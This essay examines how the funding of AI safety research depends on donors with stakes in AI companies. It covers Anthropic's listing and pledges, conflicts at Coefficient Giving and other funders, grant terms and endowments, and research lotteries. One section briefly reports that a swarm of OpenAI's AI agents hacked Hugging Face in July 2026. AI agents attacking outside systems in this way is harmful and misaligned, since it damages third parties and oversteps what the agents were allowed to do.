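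A grantee that converts donated tokens to cash or government bonds on arrival avoids the risk that the tokens will lose value, but misses any later rise. Grantees have less control over the risk that their donors' own assets will fall, and shares in the AI company Anthropic may become the next volatile asset that several donors hold. A grantee can still ask each donor what its money is invested in and how many years of promised grants it already has in cash. FTX's grantees would also have needed to verify the answer, because Bankman-Fried could have given a false one.

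## Donors with a stake in the AI companies being studied

Some grantees in the field test Anthropic's AI systems, review its safety claims or campaign for laws that would slow the company down. A damaging report or a strict law could therefore cost a donor who owns Anthropic shares a great deal of money.

### Why owning shares differs from holding an opinion

A donor who merely believes that AI is dangerous may dislike evidence against that belief, but loses no money when a grantee publishes it. But if a donor holds $10 billion of an AI company's shares and pays for an evaluator whose report cuts the share price by 1%, the donor loses $100 million, which could be many times the evaluator's annual budget. This donor is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for trials of its own drug.

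Promising to give the shares away reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If the same donor plans to keep 20% of the shares and give away the rest, the fall in price costs them $20 million personally and reduces their future grants by $80 million. A donor who thinks those grants will save lives has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high.

It is also harder to predict which findings would please a shareholder in an AI company. A law that requires expensive safety tests might hurt Anthropic less than its smaller rivals. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A ban on building more powerful systems would be a much clearer threat to Anthropic's value.

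### Ties before the listing

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant made Karnofsky, the head of the field's largest funder, partly responsible for an organisation that its other grantees might want to criticise. Open Philanthropy received no shares, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit. Dario Amodei, now Karnofsky's brother-in-law, worked at OpenAI at the time. He and his sister Daniela were among a small group who left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic.

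Two of the field's main donors invested early in Anthropic. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn among its first investors, and an Associated Press report on KSL describes Dustin Moskovitz as an early investor. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

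The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit received the shares. If that nonprofit pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, the size of those grants could still depend on Anthropic's share price. Without the name, a grantee that evaluates Anthropic cannot tell whether its funding comes partly from Anthropic shares.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar tie, since it distributes Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money. However, an investment does not always determine a donor's public position. Tallinn, for example, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

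Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic are closer than either donor's. He works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. He led development of the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous AI systems, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that his wife's disclosed holding of about 241 million shares before the listing included options and stock units that belong to him. Karnofsky no longer runs Coefficient, but he built its AI programme, and its staff now assess organisations that could one day review his employer.

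### The money that Anthropic's listing could release

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day, with a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Three pools of its shares could eventually go to charity.

Anthropic put 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. About half of its staff also take part in a matching scheme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share. The largest pool comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price.

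The table shows what each pool would be worth, in billions of dollars, at the offer price, at the 25 November low given in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and at the 3 December closing price given in UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. The staff figures are the least certain because they depend on TechCrunch's estimate.

| Pool | Offer price, $83 | Low, $73.85 | 3 December, $121.04 |
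| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 63 | 102 |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's match | 66 | 59 | 97 |
| Founders' pledge | 112 | 100 | 163 |

Between the low and 3 December, the three pools together gained about $141 billion in value. That is more than 70 times what the thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Hardly any of this money can reach grantees yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked until November 2027. The share price could fall again before then. Up to 303 million shares could become available for sale on 15 December, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

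The founders could also change their minds about their pledges, which Anthropic's prospectus calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have not settled the timing or the recipients. They can give shares away without losing their voting majority, because an entity called Founder LLC will hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Dario Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that donor-advised funds already hold. A charity that received Anthropic shares might therefore depend on the company's value without any say in how it behaves.

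The Public Benefit Fund has the closest ties to Anthropic, which wholly owns it. Anthropic may, by decision of its board, give the fund another 2% of its shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the offer price. If the shares reached $124.50, 50% above the offer price, the fund could hold 7% of the company instead of 5% and be worth 2.1 times as much as at the offer price (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5). The shares came within $2.50 of $124.50 on 3 December.

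An evaluator paid by this fund would in effect be taking money from Anthropic. But the fund may have little to do with existential-risk research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives job losses as its example of a problem the fund could address, and says the company does its safety research in-house. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The staff's pledges probably matter more to existing grantees, because more of the staff belong to the grantees' social circles.

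### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI and is beginning to fund work on the dangers of AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the two funders share several interests, including "AI resilience", which he called one of the foundation's big areas. The foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI against disease.

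A second funder with a stake in a rival company can offset the first funder's influence on some questions more than on others. If an evaluator is comparing the safety of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, donors tied to each company would prefer different answers, and their influence might partly cancel out. But both sets of donors could lose money if the evaluator concluded that governments should stop both companies from building more powerful systems.

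Money from these two companies could soon exceed all other funding in the field. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the wealth of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the $1.85 billion that the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. Her estimate assumes that donors spend 10% of their new charitable assets every year, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

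### How staff could steer research without coordinating

Anthropic's employees could change the field's direction even if they never discussed their donations. They work in the same offices, hear many of the same arguments about safety and own shares in the same company. Most people who thought the company was making the world more dangerous would have declined to join it. Many employees might sincerely prefer to fund tests that feed into Anthropic's safety policy, or research that makes its products safer, rather than campaigns for legal limits. This would be a selection effect like the one Holman and Bruner modelled, but with many small sponsors instead of one large one.

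Shared advisers could make the donors' choices more alike. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation also offer advice on large gifts. Hundreds of new donors would add far fewer independent opinions if most of them followed these three organisations. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but not "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

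Some critics already see motivated reasoning at Anthropic. Transformer reported that Karnofsky has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down. This view is convenient for a company that wants to grow quickly, but it is also reasonable, because companies are more likely to adopt safety measures that interfere little with their work. Karnofsky could hold it without owning any shares.

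One reply is that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees do not all think alike, and some may well disagree with its policies. Nearly 30 registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. That suggests closer ties to the movement than at those companies, but the registrants were less than 1% of Anthropic's staff. Berger described Anthropic's donors as individuals and said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much they would give through it.

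Even a modest amount of disagreement could send a lot of money to groups that want to restrain the company. Suppose staff give $1 billion a year to AI safety. Donors who supply 70% of it send 2% of their gifts to groups that want binding limits, and donors who supply the other 30% send 30%. Those groups would receive

(0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 10.4%

of the money, or $104 million a year. They might be much better funded than they are today, while the groups that suit Anthropic would receive almost nine times as much. Whether this would make the field more or less independent depends on whether the critics' absolute resources matter more than their share of the debate.

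Another reply is that funding from other sources is growing too. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, and established foundations such as Hewlett, Sloan and MacArthur have begun to fund work on AI safety or governance. If these sources grow fast enough, researchers who want limits on Anthropic will not need its employees' support. But Berger thinks the government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and other foundations would have to expand greatly to keep pace with the sums in the table.

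### Predictions for the next five years

Someone who set out the case against staff donors in early 2026 offered three predictions for the following five years:

- Money from Anthropic's shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

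The same person would accept that they were wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and researchers' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold is not very high. If other funders kept giving $1.85 billion a year, donors with Anthropic shares would have to give about $1.23 billion a year to reach it. That is 1.6% of the $76 billion that TechCrunch estimates for staff pledges and the company's match. The prediction is about dependence on these donors, and it could come true even if every grantee remained free to criticise the company. It would also be hard to check, since outsiders don't know how much of the field's existing money already comes from Anthropic shares.

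The other two predictions are closer to the real dispute, but slow growth has many possible causes. Donors with no shares might also think a campaign for a pause is hopeless, and METR might expand slowly because it cannot find enough qualified staff.

A better test would follow the same donors before and after they sell their shares. Suppose a group of employees gives 4% of its AI safety donations to organisations that want binding limits while it holds Anthropic shares, and 10% after selling them all. If colleagues who kept their shares went from 4% to 5% over the same period, selling would seem to account for about five percentage points of the change. Some of that difference might have another cause, since employees might sell because they had already lost faith in the company. Donor advisers could publish the totals without naming anyone, and the first large sales are only months away.

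### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reported the accusation and said it was reasonable to suspect that her group and MIRI would receive little money from the sale of Anthropic shares.

Berger has rejected a similar suspicion. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not" and that he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between the AI companies as others did. He was not answering Elmore, and his reply does not explain why her group received no grant.

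The accusation is hard to assess from one refusal, especially as Coefficient turns down most proposals. The refusal could also reflect a disagreement that began years before Anthropic existed, since Karnofsky and other leading figures had moved away from MIRI's more pessimistic view of AI by 2016. Moskovitz is also reluctant to fund work that uses up his energy and reputation, which could count against a protest group. Elmore's case would be stronger if Coefficient funded equally controversial campaigns that posed no threat to Anthropic, or if its staff had recommended a grant that someone with a stake in the company then blocked.

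### Rules for evaluators

Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

A nonprofit that kept Anthropic shares donated by employees would have a financial interest in the company. One that sold the shares immediately would own no part of Anthropic, but might still hope for more donations from the same employees. A rule that covers only ownership would let the second nonprofit review Anthropic even if Anthropic employees supplied most of the nonprofit's income.

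METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. An evaluator can refuse a company's payments fairly easily because it knows who is offering the money, but refusing money from the company's employees is much harder because they can give anonymously through donor-advised funds. Anonymity does prevent the evaluator from adjusting its findings to please the donor, but the donor can still choose the evaluator whose past findings they liked best.

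### Redwood Research and the OpenAI incident

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) uses the case to argue that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That may describe the next few years well, but it fits Redwood's existing grant less well. Coefficient made the grant a year before Anthropic's listing, and most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

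Redwood's possible conflicts also point in opposite directions. A suspicious reader might expect an unfairly harsh report because Redwood's main funder has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, or a lenient one because OpenAI chose the investigators and controlled much of the evidence. METR published its own report, so readers can at least check the two investigators against each other.

Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. The incident supports his point, because OpenAI could call on outside specialists whom donors had been paying for years. If the next incident happens at Anthropic after its staff have become large donors, it may be harder to find an investigator with no financial tie to the company.

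### Journalists with the same funders

Some outlets that report on these conflicts have similar ties. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, and Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher, Tarbell. The article that carried Elmore's accusation discloses both ties. The Associated Press also receives outside support for its philanthropy coverage, but from the Lilly Endowment.

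## Diversifying funders and protecting grantees

Researchers have less to fear from any one donor if they can turn to others, or if their grants are hard to take away. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, soon to be renamed Coefficient Giving, asked other philanthropists to start funding AI safety. The organization conceded that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the money and that other funders could correct their blind spots. For example, its staff had been slow to act on the view that better AI systems were making technical safety research more valuable, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research.

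Coefficient claimed that its suggestions to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It was trying to recruit donors at the time, but its reasons are plausible. Some good projects fall outside Good Ventures' scope, and policy groups gain credibility from donors who resemble the people they want to persuade, such as conservative donors for a conservative group or European donors for a group working on European policy.

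New donors mainly help a group survive the loss of an existing donor. They do less to give researchers freedom to choose their questions if they fund the same projects as existing donors. If a new donor pays half of a $2 million budget that Good Ventures would have covered in full, Good Ventures can spend the $1 million it saves on another project it likes. The group is then more secure, but the field's agenda may hardly change.

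### Many donors with one adviser

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into funds that several donors can join. The model was a fund against lead poisoning, to which twelve partners had committed over $125 million. A pooled fund can survive the loss of one donor, but the same staff choose all its grants, so an applicant they reject gets no money from any donor in the fund. Coefficient also draws up lists of possible grants for donors who want to make their own decisions. These donors can refuse any grant on the list, but they may never hear about a project that Coefficient left off.

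Statisticians have a formula for how much diversity is lost when opinions overlap. If n equally large donors make decisions with a correlation of r, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent donors. With 20 donors and r at 0.5, the answer is 1.9. A thousand donors would still be worth just under 2, whereas reducing r to 0.1 would make the original 20 worth 6.9. The formula also works for donors who own the same assets. Ten donors whose wealth has a correlation of 0.8 are about as secure a source of income as 1.2 unrelated ones.

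Longview Philanthropy advises donors independently of Coefficient, though Coefficient gave it early operating support. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Longview sends reports on its private funds to their donors but does not publish them, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Keeping these reports private lets Longview support confidential or unusually risky projects, but outsiders can't check how far its choices differ from Coefficient's.

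The Astralis Foundation has gone further in limiting whose money it takes. Manifund reports that no single donor dominates it and that it refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. Its grantees can therefore criticise those companies with less risk to their funding, but Astralis turns away what may soon be the field's largest source of money. Researchers who want an alternative to Coefficient also can't apply to Astralis uninvited.

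### EA Funds and Open Philanthropy

EA Funds, which makes grants with donations from the public, has struggled to become independent of Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead, an early manager of its Long-Term Future Fund, was supposed to make grants that he could not make through Open Philanthropy, but he found fewer of them than expected, according to his resignation statement in *EA Funds*.

By 2023, the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund also worked at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who supervised them there, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that year that both chairs would step down and that the head would meet with a different board member instead of Zabel. One aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

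Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants to the two funds with a temporary match, paying $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Other donors could then influence how much the funds received, but Open Philanthropy still supplied two-thirds of the money raised through the match. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to receive $360,000 a month, including the match, but wanted to make about $1 million in grants a month. By late December, donors had used all of its match but only $1.3 million of the Infrastructure Fund's.

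Researchers can be afraid of small funders too. One applicant wrote in reply to the announcement that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of their decision to close a project called AI Safety Support, and that they "might find the courage" to say more in public.

In July 2025 EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which reduced the number of independent funders. Caleb, Zach and Oscar, in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, acknowledged that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money and that grantmakers inside CEA could be biased towards its interests. They thought the gain in stability was worth it. The loss may be modest, because the two had been one project until 2020 and donations to each fund are still reserved for that fund's grants. Open Philanthropy was no longer paying for those grants, but its *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025*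 (2025) records $602,000 for staff and other running costs. Zach and Oscar (2026) still list dependence on a single funder among the risks they want to reduce.

When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, it had given just under $35 million in total, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety and related work that month. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor fund has about $1 million to start with and takes applications from anyone with an early-stage project. That widens the choice of research questions within AI, but for now the fund will support biosecurity or nuclear weapons work only where it overlaps with AI.

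### Government money and the Alignment Project

A government can pay for research that private donors neglect, and its funding doesn't depend on their wealth. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for AI alignment research. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The project's £27 million comes from companies and philanthropists as well as governments.

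OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the UK's AI alignment project, about 21% of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence which projects are selected and will fund more of those already vetted. This is credible because OpenAI joined after the selection process was under way. But Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was on the project's advisory board from the start, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted.

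The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Another adviser, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the first grants. He may have taken no part in that decision, but a public register of interests and recusals would let outsiders check.

Public money offers researchers little security if the programme runs only once. The UK AI Security Institute had promised to open applications for another round in summer 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

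### Safer terms for grants

A group that can't find a second donor may be able to negotiate better terms with the one it has. Unrestricted money protects researchers' freedom to choose their questions, as it did at FHI after 2018, but the donor has to accept that some of it will fund work they consider useless. Multi-year grants let researchers publish an unwelcome conclusion without facing a renewal decision the next month.

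Long grants can also increase dependence. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to expand, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its three-year grant. If Coefficient then stopped funding Epoch, Epoch would have to replace much more money than before. Donors can reduce this risk by adding 10% to each annual grant for savings. After five years the group would have six months' spending in reserve, though the donor would have less to spend on other projects.

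Notice before a funder withdraws also helps a group survive, as it did when MacArthur left nuclear security, but donors must keep paying for work they no longer consider a priority. Notice can also lead grantees to lay off staff in preparation for a withdrawal that never happens. After Coefficient's 2023 commitment, GiveWell did not expect Coefficient's support to continue past 2025. Coefficient instead renewed it and later raised its commitment for 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion.

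Individual grantees are often more exposed to funders' decisions than organizations are. On 3 October 2026, three days after publishing its recommendations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". A contract could allow funders to withdraw a grant after awarding it only for fraud or misuse of the money. That would protect free speech, but donors might then investigate applicants' opinions more thoroughly before making an award.

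Some groups limit the share of their income that any one donor can supply. Under a 50% cap, each dollar from other donors lets the group accept one more dollar from its main donor, while a one-third cap allows 50 cents. In general, a cap of c allows c ÷ (1 − c) dollars. Coefficient says its grantees' targets create an implicit match of roughly one-for-one, and it has occasionally offered formal matches at that rate too.

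Caps can be very expensive for a group with few other supporters. MATS received about $0.9 million from other donors in 2025, so a 50% cap would have limited it to about $0.9 million from Coefficient and Good Ventures, instead of $20.0 million. A cap that tightened over several years would do less damage.

### What an endowment costs

An endowment is a group's strongest protection against losing a donor. The group invests the gift and spends only a small part each year. At a 4% payout, it needs $25 million to spend $1 million a year. The investments must earn 4% a year after inflation and costs for that income to keep its value.

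Annual grants of $1 million cost a donor much less if renewal isn't guaranteed. If the donor can earn the same 4% and has a 90% chance of renewing each year, the expected cost in today's money is $1 million ÷ (0.04 + 0.10) = $7.1 million, where 0.10 is the yearly chance of stopping. A fund that pays out $1 million a year and is spent after ten years would cost $8.1 million.

| Arrangement | Cost today | Chance of payment in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
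| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual grants, 90% renewal | $7.1 million (expected) | 66% | 39% | 14% |
| Ten-year fund | $8.1 million | 100% | 100% | 0% without a new gift |
| Permanent endowment | $25 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table ignores bad years in the markets, which would reduce the endowment's payout. Large groups would also need very large endowments. Replacing Redwood Research's current grant, worth over $35 million a year, would require an endowment of at least $875 million, which is most of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

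Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years have a good reason not to endow a research group. A $25 million endowment would give one group $5 million of income to spend in its first five years. Spent directly, the same gift could fund five such groups over that period. James Martin's gift to Oxford shows that an endowment can help an unfashionable subject get started, but the endowment belonged to the school that supported the Future of Humanity Institute, not to the institute.

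An endowed group may also face little pressure to correct its errors. Its researchers could defend a mistaken forecast for 20 years and still collect their salaries. The ten-year fund seems a better compromise for most groups because it costs only slightly more than the annual grants in this example, and the group has to persuade someone of its value before the money runs out.

### Rules for funders

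Funders can also limit their own power. Several of these rules have precedents, though most fall short of the full remedy.

| Rule | Freedom it mainly protects | Main cost | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public register of grantmakers' interests | Criticising colleagues and donors | Less privacy, and few reviewers without ties | Gates Foundation staff disclose posts at prospective grantees |
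| No donor review of drafts | Reaching any conclusion | Donors can't point out errors before publication | RAND says its guidelines prevent funders from influencing findings |
| Published reasons for refusals | Choosing questions | Staff time and embarrassed applicants | The Transformative AI Fund promises to explain some of its grants, but not its refusals |
| Outside evaluation of the funder | Criticising donors | Fees and grantees' time | MacArthur's evaluation of its nuclear exit |
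| Board with a majority of non-donors | Choosing questions | Donors may give less | EA Funds' head stopped reporting to a board member from Open Philanthropy |

A funder could publish how many proposals it rejected for quality, for timing, or because its donors had ruled out the topic. This would take little time, whereas spending half an hour explaining each of 2,000 rejections would take 1,000 hours. Such figures might have settled part of the 2024 dispute between Habryka and Muehlhauser. An outside evaluator could also interview grantees confidentially, but a funder that chooses and pays the evaluator might pick a friendly one. It would help if another organisation chose the evaluator and the funder promised in advance to publish the findings.

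An independent board at Coefficient would have limited power, because Good Ventures could still refuse to pay for the grants the board approved. Donors who want to bind themselves to a board's decisions have to hand over the money before the board makes them.

Coefficient announced a stricter conflict-of-interest rule in October 2026, according to Manifund. By default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient's policy grants stay independent of those companies' profits. The drawback is that any gains will not fund more research on AI or biosecurity. The rule may not cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, since that investment is older.

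### The costs of having many funders

More funders mean more applications and reports. If each of five donors takes three weeks of a senior researcher's time every year, fundraising consumes 15 weeks, or 29% of the year. Shared application forms can save some of this time. One large donor can also decide very quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. But neglecting fundraising causes problems later. The head of EA Funds estimated in 2023 that his team spent about 100 times as long on evaluating and prioritising grants as on raising money, and thought it should raise more.

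Additional donors can also make it harder to fund controversial work if each one can block a grant. If four donors each independently object to 15% of proposals, only 52% will get past all four. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had this kind of trouble in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn in its main round. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward. Nine outside organisations were also asked for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The fund later clarified that these organisations had no veto, although its earlier messages had suggested they did.

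Moskovitz's arrival may not have caused those problems, and he provided almost half of the money. But researchers gain more from a new donor who can fund a project alone than from one whose approval is needed in addition to that of existing donors.

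## Lotteries, public panels and delegated grantmaking

Even when a funder adds donors, a few staff or advisers usually still compare the proposals and pick the ones they think best. A funder can give these people less control by drawing lots among good proposals, giving outsiders budgets to spend, or asking the public. Research councils have tried lotteries, while existential-risk donors have mostly preferred to delegate to people they trust.

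### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a research lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals but do not rank the rest. The funder then draws from the proposals that passed until the money runs out. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also describes a three-step version, in which reviewers fund the best proposals outright and the draw is used only for the middle group.

The main argument for a lottery is that competing for grants wastes time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey finding that academics at top American universities spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals. They modelled grant competitions as contests in which each applicant decides how much effort to put into a proposal. A good idea is easier to write up well, so the effort helps the funder find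 good projects, but the funder has no other use for the proposals.

If reviewers judge perfectly, the winners have to write proposals so strong that someone just below the funding line would lose by trying to match them. When there are fewer grants, the person just below the line has a better idea and more reason to compete, so the winners have to work harder too. In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, and good ones are rare. If the funder supports a share p of researchers, the idea at the funding line is worth

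v* = 1 − 0.75 × √p

and a winner whose idea is worth v wastes v*² ÷ v on the proposal, after allowing for what they learned by writing it. The table shows the averages per funded project that follow from these formulas. The 5.7% row matches the success rate in the grantmaking.ai competition for AI safety projects.

| Method | Value of project | Effort wasted | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
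| Ranking, 45% funded | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Ranking, 15% funded | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Ranking, 5.7% funded | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Draw among the top 45%, however many win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

A lottery limits wasted effort because applicants compete only for a chance of a grant. If 45% of researchers qualify and the funder can pay for 15%, each qualifier has a one-in-three chance and puts in a third as much effort as if qualifying guaranteed a grant. There are three qualifiers for each grant, so the wasted effort per grant is the same as if the funder had supported all 45%. But the lottery lowers the average value of a funded project from 0.81 to 0.66.

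Gross and Bergstrom did not fit these numbers to data, and their range of values favours lotteries because the best idea in the top 45% is only about twice as valuable as the worst. A donor who thinks a few projects are far more valuable than the rest would lose much more from a draw. Suppose ten projects qualify, one worth 20 and the others worth 1 each, and the funder can afford two. Perfect reviewers would choose projects worth 21 in total, while a draw would average 5.8. However, the draw loses nothing if the reviewers can't tell which project is worth 20.

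Gross and Bergstrom also found that applicants who want a grant for prestige or promotion waste more effort without helping the funder choose better. If grants are also scarce, the competition can do science more harm than good. Shortening the application may not reduce the effort. After Australia's medical research council halved the length of one application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it.

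### What lotteries have done in practice

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a draw in 2013. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* describes grants of NZ$150,000, for which reviewers judged whether the research could be transformative and whether it was exploratory but viable. A proposal entered the draw if most reviewers answered yes to both questions.

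Because winners were chosen by chance, the scheme was also an experiment on what grants achieve. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Winners also received 1.06 times as many citations. Counting papers over four years is a poor way to judge research that was meant to be transformative.

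Existential-risk funders could run the same experiment. According to Manifund, grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed 91 applications in a round that funded 33. A draw among the 91 would have given each a 36% chance of funding and left 58 comparable unfunded applicants to follow. The sample would be about the same size as in the New Zealand experiment, so the organisers would probably need several rounds to learn much.

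The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only to break ties. It tested this on a fellowship scheme between 2018 and 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. Staff put the numbers of the tied proposals into opaque capsules, draw them from a clear bowl and film the draw, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. In one round in March 2021, the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals. Some panel members feared that reviewers were bunching their scores at the top of the scale and sending too many proposals into the draw. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an outside review, found little basis for these fears. The SNSF reported in the University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* that applicants generally accepted the draw. That may be partly because it decides so few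 cases, which also means it takes very little power from the panels.

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, has awarded a small number of grants by lottery since 2017, mainly for riskier and more exploratory work. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a donor allocated most of its money by lottery.

The British Academy's trial is more informative. Since 2022, the academy has drawn lots for its small grants of about £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Applications have risen from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and around 60% pass the quality threshold, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (who works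 for the academy) estimated in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (2025) that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, using data that also covered two of the academy's fellowship schemes.

The draw seems to have changed the results mainly by changing who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after 2022. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reports an analysis of earlier rounds, which found that a draw among the same applicants would not have changed awards by ethnicity, gender or institution. But the interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest that the draw itself also had an effect. Non-white researchers rose from 25% to 35% of applicants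 and from 19% to 34% of winners, so the gap between the two shares narrowed from six percentage points to one.

Lotteries might attract sceptics to existential-risk research if they attract people who expected reviewers to reject them. The British Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said more projects that "go against the stream" were winning grants, but neither he nor the academy has published a count. The academy has extended its lottery trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to see what the research produces.

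Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education holds its lottery before any expert reads a proposal. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its 2024 round, in which 5,792 eligible applicants sent short outlines. The foundation drew 500, invited them to write full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimated that applying and reviewing cost €4.2 million in total, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to write a full proposal had done so. Women received about 47% of awards in the two lottery years and 38% the year before, when the foundation considered proposals first come, first served. That baseline may have penalised people who could not apply quickly.

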